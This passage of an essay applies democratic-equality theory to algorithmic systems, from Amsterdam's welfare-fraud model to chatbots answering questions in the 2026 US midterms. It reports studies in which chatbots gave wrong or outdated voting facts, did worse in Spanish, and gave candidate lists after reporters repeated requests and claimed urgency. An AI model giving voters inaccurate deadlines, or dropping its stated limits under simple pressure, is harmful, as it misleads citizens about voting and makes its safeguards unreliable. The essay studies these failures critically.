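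Participation can also exploit the people it is supposed to help. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who describes how institutions exclude a group for years and then expect its members to explain what the institution has missed. She compares this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. An institution may also invite people to speak but hold them to a standard of proof they can't meet. For example, it might ask people of colour about everyday slights and then make them prove that each one wasn't a misunderstanding.

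Smart Check shows how such work can benefit the institution rather than the participants. Welfare recipients on the Participation Council had asked the city not to build the model, and the council's criticism led to a version with fewer discriminatory variables. If the pilot had succeeded, they would have helped give the city a better tool for investigating welfare recipients.

Paying participants is an obvious remedy and need not cost much. If Amsterdam had paid 15 people €30 an hour for 50 hours each, it would have spent €22,500, or about 4% of what the city estimates it spent on Smart Check. But some recipients can't work because of illness, and others could lose part of the money if the welfare office counted it as income. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that officials must sometimes find another way to learn what such people need. They also suggest focusing participation on governance rather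 than design, because deciding whether to use a system requires less unpaid expertise than improving it and serves participants' own interests more directly.

Amsterdam's new advisory council receives a capped allowance for expenses, and city staff arrange its meetings, explain policy and write its advice according to its wishes. The staff's help saves members a lot of work, but it could also make the advice less independent, because a member who wants to criticize the city's algorithm may have to ask a city employee to write the criticism.

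Companies and governments also have a reputational reason to invite participation. It is hard to prove that this is their only motive, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Huang and colleagues published their data and the code they used to build the constitution, and OpenAI released its data and admitted to weaknesses in its method. A company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to do either. The motive also matters less than whether participants can affect a decision the organisation would rather not change. An organisation can make this easier to judge by announcing beforehand which decisions are open to change.

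### Simons's proposals and economic power

Voluntary participation leaves companies free to ignore what people tell them. Simons wants laws to change this, and Hu's Boston Review article describes two of his proposals. An AI Equality Act would require every institution that uses predictive tools to show that it has made reasonable efforts not to compound social inequalities and, in some settings, to reduce them. These duties would apply from the start, without anyone having to prove that a system had harmed them.

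Amsterdam might well have met this standard, because it tested for bias, changed the model and stopped when it couldn't rule out discrimination. An employer that bought hiring software without testing it would fail it. The act would therefore prevent much carelessness, but it would not by itself have given welfare recipients more control over Smart Check.

Simons also proposes "democratic utilities", in which citizens would help to design and govern digital infrastructure. Governments have long regulated companies that provide basic infrastructure, such as water and electricity, as public utilities. Simons thinks Google and Meta have comparable power over public debate, but he doesn't want state-appointed regulators to run the places where citizens criticise the state. Citizens might take part through citizens' assemblies and other small public meetings, along with changes to how companies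 make decisions. They could then put a subject such as the ranking of local news on the agenda without waiting for a company to ask about it. Simons would also separate digital infrastructure from advertising revenue.

Hu likes the aim but doubts that such reforms can overcome the economic power that makes them necessary. Companies that profit from the present system also have the money to resist regulation. Simons writes that democracy should come before capitalism, but Hu thinks he passes too quickly over this problem. In her view, people have to win the power to put their values into practice as well as the chance to debate them.

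Hu's doubt is well founded for the largest companies. Separating a social network from its advertising income would threaten its whole business, so its owners would fight hard to prevent it. An assembly that could only advise them would probably get no more than small changes to the feed. But her point applies less to the AI Equality Act, which would leave most companies' sources of income alone. Democracies have also passed anti-discrimination laws despite business opposition.

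Economic power also cannot fully explain weak participation. Amsterdam had no shareholders to please, yet its welfare recipients could not stop Smart Check or make the city work on their paperwork instead. Officials wanted to save money, had already put years into the project, and believed in it. Public ownership would not remove those pressures. A democratic utility would therefore need clear rules about who can raise a subject, when officials must tell people about a plan, and which decisions require those people's consent.

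### Who takes part when a system crosses borders

Those rules would also have to define who belongs to "the people". Amsterdam had a fairly clear group to consult, but even there the elections that Himmelreich relies on left out some applicants. Those without Dutch nationality, whom the first model wrongly flagged more often, can't vote for the national parliament that makes welfare law. The problem is much larger for a chatbot with users all over the world.

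Political philosophers call the question of who should take part in a decision the boundary problem. Under the "all-affected" principle, everyone a decision affects should have a right to take part in it. For a popular chatbot, this would include users in most countries and translators who never use it but lose work because of it. The "all-subjected" principle includes only people who are subject to a decision, usually meaning that someone can force them to comply. This covers Amsterdam's welfare applicants but perhaps none of a chatbot's users, who can close the program. The all-affected group seems too large to govern anything together, while the all-subjected principle leaves a powerful company answerable to nobody.

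Relational egalitarians start from the view that people who are socially related should decide things together as equals. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account*, show that who should decide together depends on what "socially related" means. It could mean that people can communicate or interact, or that they can wrong each other in ways that relational egalitarians condemn, such as racism or domination. In either case, the ability might have to be mutual, or one direction might be enough.

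Take a market trader in Kenya who relies on a chatbot from an American company. The four possible views give different answers about whether she and the company are socially related:

| | One direction is enough | Both directions are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to wrong | Yes, because the company could have its chatbot demean her | Doubtful, because she has little power over the company |
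| Ability to communicate | Yes, because the company's messages reach her | Only if she has some way to reply to the company |

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that no single view of social relations works for both justice and democracy. They imagine a racist nurse who insults a Black patient. The patient is paralysed and can't communicate, so he or she can't wrong the nurse in return. If social relations must run in both directions, these two have none, and relational egalitarians can't explain why the insult is unjust. Justice therefore seems to require only a relation that runs one way.

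But if one-way communication is also enough for democracy, the right to take part extends very far. Someone could write a letter to be read in twenty years and die before then. The writer would still have communicated with the living, and so would apparently deserve a share in their decisions. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen treat it as settled that the dead should not have a share, but leave open whether future people should.

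They think the least bad solution may be to use one idea of social relations for justice and another for democracy. The drawback is that relational equality becomes two theories rather than one, but this seems worth accepting for AI. An American company would owe the Kenyan trader fair treatment simply because its product can demean or deceive her, but this alone would not entitle her to vote on its rules.

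Kolodny's account of why democracy matters supports this division. According to Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen, he thinks three features make political decisions special: people can't usually escape them at will, the state backs them with force, and no higher authority can overrule them. A welfare rule comes close to having all three, while a chatbot's rules mostly have none, as long as users can switch to another product and governments can regulate the company. If the trader's bank and local clinic both began to rely on the same chatbot, she would find it harder to escape and would have a stronger claim to a share in decisions about it.

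Until then, her own government could represent her by regulating the company, and the arguments about voice would still give the company a reason to listen to her. OpenAI's survey included people in Kenya, but the company decided which countries to include. A right to take part would have to belong to her whether or not a company chose to ask.

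## Conflicts within the standard and comparison with rival standards

A general-purpose chatbot that people ask about elections is a good case for applying all five demands together, because voting is close to the centre of equal citizenship and no public body decided that chatbots should help people vote.

### Chatbots in the 2026 American midterms

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Fewer had used or planned to use it to find out how to vote (12%) or to decide whom to vote for (10%).

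This last use looks much rarer in company records. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Both figures could be right, because the poll counts people and the company counts conversations. Someone who has a thousand conversations a year and asks about her ballot in one of them counts fully in the poll, but that conversation is only 0.1% of her total. The company also took its sample in September, when 0.51% of conversations were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

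The day before the vote, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The figures on voting facts came from a study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder describes the results in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers put common Google searches to seven AI products. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

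NPR also ran its own test, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises. Reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to support. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates.

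OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to get a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about the lists, but not about the voting facts, since those researchers used ordinary searches. Anthropic said that part of the study had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared this interface with the website and found similar results. Anthropic also said that Claude's lists merely applied the criteria in the prompts. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, Meta pointed to its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not respond.

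Error rates depend heavily on what researchers count. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections contained a factual error, but the study's questions covered more than how to vote.

None of these figures shows that chatbots leave voters worse informed than they would otherwise be. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the researcher Morgan Wack says that people should compare AI with existing search tools, which were never neutral or perfectly useful. A voter without a chatbot might search the web, ask a relative or call a county office during business hours. To know whether the chatbot helps her, researchers would also have to measure how often those sources mislead people.

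### Answers in Spanish

There is better evidence that chatbots serve some citizens worse than others. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models the same questions about voting in ten states, in both English and Spanish. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete and 12% were wrong or outdated. In Spanish, the figures were 55% and 18%. Spanish answers were also more likely to leave out a step or an exception that a voter would need.

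Every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. GPT-5.5 did better in Spanish than four of the other models did in English. A Spanish speaker who chose the right product would lose little, but she couldn't easily tell which one it was.

The researchers asked each question only once, chose states with recent changes or disputes, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, so the exact figures could differ under other conditions. But they collected 900 answers about voting in each language, so a gap of 16 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

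Gardner found that in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Refusing to answer is safer than giving a wrong deadline if the refusal directs the voter to a good source. But when Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of the links led to a page in Spanish.

Anderson's example of literacy doesn't excuse this gap, even though she writes that the guarantee in the United States covers reading in English. A citizen who isn't fluent in English is entitled to effective access to the ballot this November, and teaching her the language would provide it only for some later election.

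Much less is known about other groups. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

### The five demands applied to the chatbot

| Demand | What the evidence shows | What nobody has established |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Answers are worse in Spanish | How many people lost a vote because of this |
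| Deliberation | Chatbots usually correct false claims, but no other citizen has to respond | Whether users then discuss politics more or less with other people |
| Critical reflection | Most users want information; more want help deciding in obscure contests | Whether they would have thought harder without a chatbot |
| Explanation | Answers often cite sources, but frequently not the official one | How often users check |
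| Participation | Companies change the rules themselves | What rules voters would choose |

The chatbot fails the first demand on present evidence, at least for Spanish speakers, and largely fails the last. CyberScoop reports that Google replaced written summaries with links for some election searches in February, between two rounds of a study. That may have been a sensible precaution, but voters had no part in the decision. Anthropic similarly changed Claude's default instructions on voting advice.

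Explanation is a smaller problem when chatbots answer voters' questions than it is in a benefits office, because a chatbot doesn't decide whether anyone may vote. A voter needs to be able to check the deadline a chatbot gives her, but she doesn't need to know how the language model works. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers and found that AI products directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Companies could fix most of this by adding a link to that website.

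The results on deliberation are more encouraging. When de la Fuente and colleagues put false or misleading claims about elections to the models in English, no model affirmed them more than 4% of the time. A user may therefore arrive at a discussion with fewer mistaken beliefs. But if she complains to a chatbot that her polling station has no ramp, her complaint doesn't reach the county.

### A fair vote for an unfair service

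Suppose a county proposes replacing its telephone helpline for voters with a chatbot, and it holds open hearings and pays people to attend. Spanish-speaking residents object that the chatbot's answers are worse in Spanish. Other residents listen and reply, and the elected council approves the chatbot anyway because the savings will keep polling stations open later. The process satisfies the demands for deliberation and participation, but the result makes voting harder for a minority.

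Anderson's theory partly ranks the demands. Citizens owe each other the conditions of equal standing, so a majority can't vote those conditions away. If the helpline is the only reliable way for some citizens to learn how to vote, the county must keep it or provide something as good. If those citizens have another good source in Spanish, the council is free to make a choice they dislike.

This ranking is less useful when people disagree about which situation they are in. If the council decides which one applies, the majority judges its own case, but if a court decides, a few judges can overrule everyone else. To narrow the disagreement, defenders of democratic equality can suggest that the county publish the chatbot's error rates in both languages before the vote and commit to restoring the helpline if the gap exceeds an agreed figure. Someone would still have to choose the figure, but the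 Spanish speakers would not have to win another political fight each time the chatbot failed them.

### An opaque system that helps more people

Suppose a county checks the signatures on postal ballots. Its published rules wrongly reject 200 of 10,000 valid ballots, mostly from elderly and disabled people whose handwriting has changed. A new model would wrongly reject only 80, but no one can explain its decisions. The model does better on equal opportunity but worse on the demand for explanation.

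Anderson's list doesn't settle this conflict, because it includes both the vote and knowledge of one's own situation. The county could avoid much of it by letting the model accept ballots but never reject them. Staff would examine every ballot the model didn't accept, tell the voter what seemed wrong, and give her time to correct it. The 80 voters would then face a delay instead of losing their votes. The county would need to pay for the staff and check that the model wasn't accepting forgeries.

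The same solution would not work for the bank with only fifty trainee posts, and the theory offers no way to weigh wider access against better explanations in that case. Its defenders can ask the bank to justify its choice to those who lose by it, but honest people could still disagree about whether the bank had done so.

### Quick answers and less reflection

One voter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he used a chatbot because he no longer had the time or desire to research candidates. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. People can probably learn the most from a chatbot in these contests, but they are also least likely to notice its mistakes there.

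Anderson's theory guarantees that people have access to reflection, not that they reflect, so it generally lets the man take the quick answer. He may also have given up less than it seems, since without the chatbot he might have read about every judge or just chosen the one with a familiar name.

His choice also affects other people. If 10,000 of the 100,000 voters in a judicial race follow a chatbot's suggestion, and the suggestions favour one candidate by 60% to 40%, she gains a net 2,000 votes, or two percentage points. Careless voters' separate mistakes may partly cancel out, but mistakes from a shared model don't, and the same problem arises when employers share hiring software. Whether chatbots have such an effect on real elections is unknown.

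A chatbot could lessen the conflict by asking what matters to the voter, explaining where each candidate stands, linking to the evidence and leaving the choice to her. Refusing all such help would protect independent judgement only if people then did their own research.

Partial refusals create another inequality. In NPR's test, people who pressed the chatbots got lists, so someone who accepted the first refusal would have got less help. None of the five chatbots gave a list to the third invented voter, an independent worried about the cost of living. The test was small, but it suggests that a rule against recommendations may mostly affect people who are polite or undecided. The fairest rule would give everyone the same help, whatever that help was.

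### Three rival standards

Other standards also find fault with election chatbots, but for different reasons. Three imaginary versions make the differences clearer:

- **The uneven chatbot.** An update makes its English answers better and its Spanish answers worse, with more correct answers overall.
- **The private chatbot.** It is accurate in every language, but most voters have no other practical source, and its owner can change what it tells them at any time.
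- **The lazy voter's chatbot.** It is accurate and under public control, but people copy its suggestions without thinking.

| Standard | Uneven | Private | Lazy voter's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based views | Acceptable if the gain outweighs the loss | Acceptable while results stay good | Depends on whether people vote better |
| Non-domination | No direct objection | Objectionable | No direct objection |
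| Human rights | Objectionable if the state relies on it | The state must prevent manipulation | No objection without manipulation |
| Democratic equality | Objectionable if Spanish speakers have too little access | Objectionable | Objectionable if people lose the ability to judge |

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue for judging algorithms by their consequences. They show that imposing popular statistical definitions of fairness typically leads to policies that are worse than an available alternative on every goal the policymaker cares about. In their college admissions example, such a rule can produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared. In *Egalitarianism and Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Sune Holm connects this kind of criticism to the levelling-down objection, that equality can require making some people worse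 off and nobody better off. He also develops a reply on behalf of egalitarians.

A company whose system answers worse in Spanish than in English could close the gap by making the English answers equally bad. Democratic equality doesn't require this, because it would bring Spanish speakers no closer to equal standing.

The two standards differ more on the uneven chatbot. Suppose 10,000 people ask in English and 1,000 in Spanish, and the update raises English accuracy from 71% to 75% but lowers Spanish accuracy from 55% to 40%. English speakers get 400 more good answers and Spanish speakers get 150 fewer. Someone who only counts good answers should approve the update, because the total rises by 250.

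An outcome-based view can give some answers more weight than others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues allow for goals such as diversity, and if each good answer lost in Spanish counted three times as much, the loss of 450 would exceed the gain of 400. The calculation doesn't supply that weight, but democratic equality offers a reason for it, which is that the people who lose are already closer to exclusion from public life. Outcome-based views, in turn, have the advantage of requiring people to state how much they would give up for a fairer system.

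Republican political philosophers object to domination, meaning subjection to another's power to interfere at will. In *Social Equality and the Stateless Society*, Flanigan (2022) recalls Philip Pettit's example of Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband has power over her. Even if he is kind, her freedom still depends on his kindness. Likewise, a private chatbot's accuracy doesn't free voters from its owner's power.

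Real voters are less dependent than Nora because they can still use an official website. Their position would become more like hers if counties closed their helplines and told everyone to ask a chatbot. Non-domination explains what would be wrong with this more directly than an accuracy score could. It applies less well to the Spanish speaker who gets an honestly mistaken deadline, because no one has used power over her at will. It also doesn't directly require anyone to help people think for themselves.

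Human rights law puts the main duty on governments. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to vote without discrimination, including discrimination based on language. In 1996, the UN Human Rights Committee advised that information about voting should be available in minority languages and that voters should be able to form opinions free of manipulative interference. On this view, the state must provide accurate voting information in Spanish whether or not chatbots do.

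The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty written by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, requires countries to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. It covers public authorities and companies that act for them. Countries must also address the risks from other companies, but have more choice about how. Most election chatbots fall under this looser rule because they belong to companies that no government has asked to inform voters.

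The convention opened for signature in September 2024. It enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it fully binds only those that ratify. The United States was among the first to sign, but a signature alone gives American voters no claim under the treaty against a chatbot company.

Human rights have official texts, and sometimes courts, which democratic equality lacks. They are also easier to defend to people who disagree about what equality means. But they usually set minimum conditions, so a government could respect everyone's right to form opinions while companies alone decided how chatbots discuss politics.

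### Whether democracy creates its own hierarchy

All these comparisons assume that democratic control is at least part of the remedy for unequal power. Flanigan doubts this on egalitarian grounds, because officials can command citizens who can't command them in return. If equality means that nobody lives under another person's rule, an elected government violates it too.

Flanigan imagines three siblings who jointly manage an inherited estate. They ought to treat each other as equals, but an outsider who forced them to would create another unequal relationship, even if the estate then ran more fairly. She concludes that the ideal society of equals would have no state. She accepts that this is infeasible, because without a state people would form private hierarchies. But she thinks egalitarians should want less government than they usually do, and should not use votes to decide what people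 could decide separately. She adds that democracies place citizens above non-citizens and sometimes majorities above minorities.

Flanigan cites two replies. Anderson observes that anarchists never won a wide following because they rejected parliamentary politics and favoured violent revolution. That may explain why anarchism failed, but it doesn't show that officials and citizens are equals. Kolodny's reply is better. He grants that social equality doesn't require a state, but argues that people will make political decisions anyway, so they need equal opportunities to influence them.

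A clerk who can remove a name from the electoral roll has a power that the voter lacks, even if both voted for the clerk's boss. Democratic equality can reduce this inequality by requiring the clerk to give reasons and allowing the voter to appeal, but it can't eliminate the inequality, so its defenders should treat official power as a drawback.

Flanigan's point about deciding separately is useful for chatbots. An elected commission that controlled what every chatbot could say about candidates would take power from companies and give it to politicians, who have even more to gain from the answers. People need to agree on the date of the election, but not on one chatbot's style of political argument, because each person can choose her own chatbot. A government could therefore set standards for facts about voting and leave most political discussion unregulated.

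This limits democratic control but doesn't make it unnecessary. A job applicant can't choose the employer's software separately from the job, and Flanigan herself assumes that some political hierarchy is needed to restrain private hierarchies.

### Whether democratic control can reach AI companies

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, raises the opposite worry, that governments will have too little power over AI. He describes a first stage in which companies make money from new technology by working within the law or its gaps, and a second in which autonomous systems act in ways that the law can't classify as legal or illegal. A model isn't a legal person and doesn't fear punishment, so Veitch thinks it makes no sense to apply legal rules to it. He argues that even the strictest authoritarian governments can't control such systems.

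The second stage is unconvincing for ordinary chatbots. The law can hold a company responsible for a model without treating the model as a person, much as it holds owners responsible for dangerous dogs. Google's change to its election answers shows that a company can alter such a product quickly, so a legislature could order it to. Veitch has a stronger case with software agents that control their own money and run on many computers at once, because there may be no obvious company to sue, but few voters get their election information from such agents.

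Veitch's argument about the economy is harder to dismiss. Governments of every kind compete for growth, so they have reasons to welcome AI before they know how to control it. He cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that companies can move across borders more easily than regulators can. Many of the same companies also sell governments technology for security and surveillance, which makes those governments reluctant to reveal how it works. If a single American state required companies to test their answers in Spanish, some might block election questions there, which would cost them little and leave voters without the service.

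But a company that builds its next data centre in another country can't take its customers along, and few companies would want to lose a market as large as the United States or the European Union. Governments therefore have more power over how a product treats people than over where companies invest or how fast they develop AI. Veitch is right that capitalism makes democratic control harder, but he doesn't show that it makes control impossible.

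Public bodies can also influence chatbots without regulating them. De la Fuente and colleagues found that most sources the models cited came from election officials and civil society organisations. A county that publishes its deadlines clearly in Spanish, on pages that search software can read, may improve several companies' answers at once. Clear pages would also help voters who never use a chatbot.
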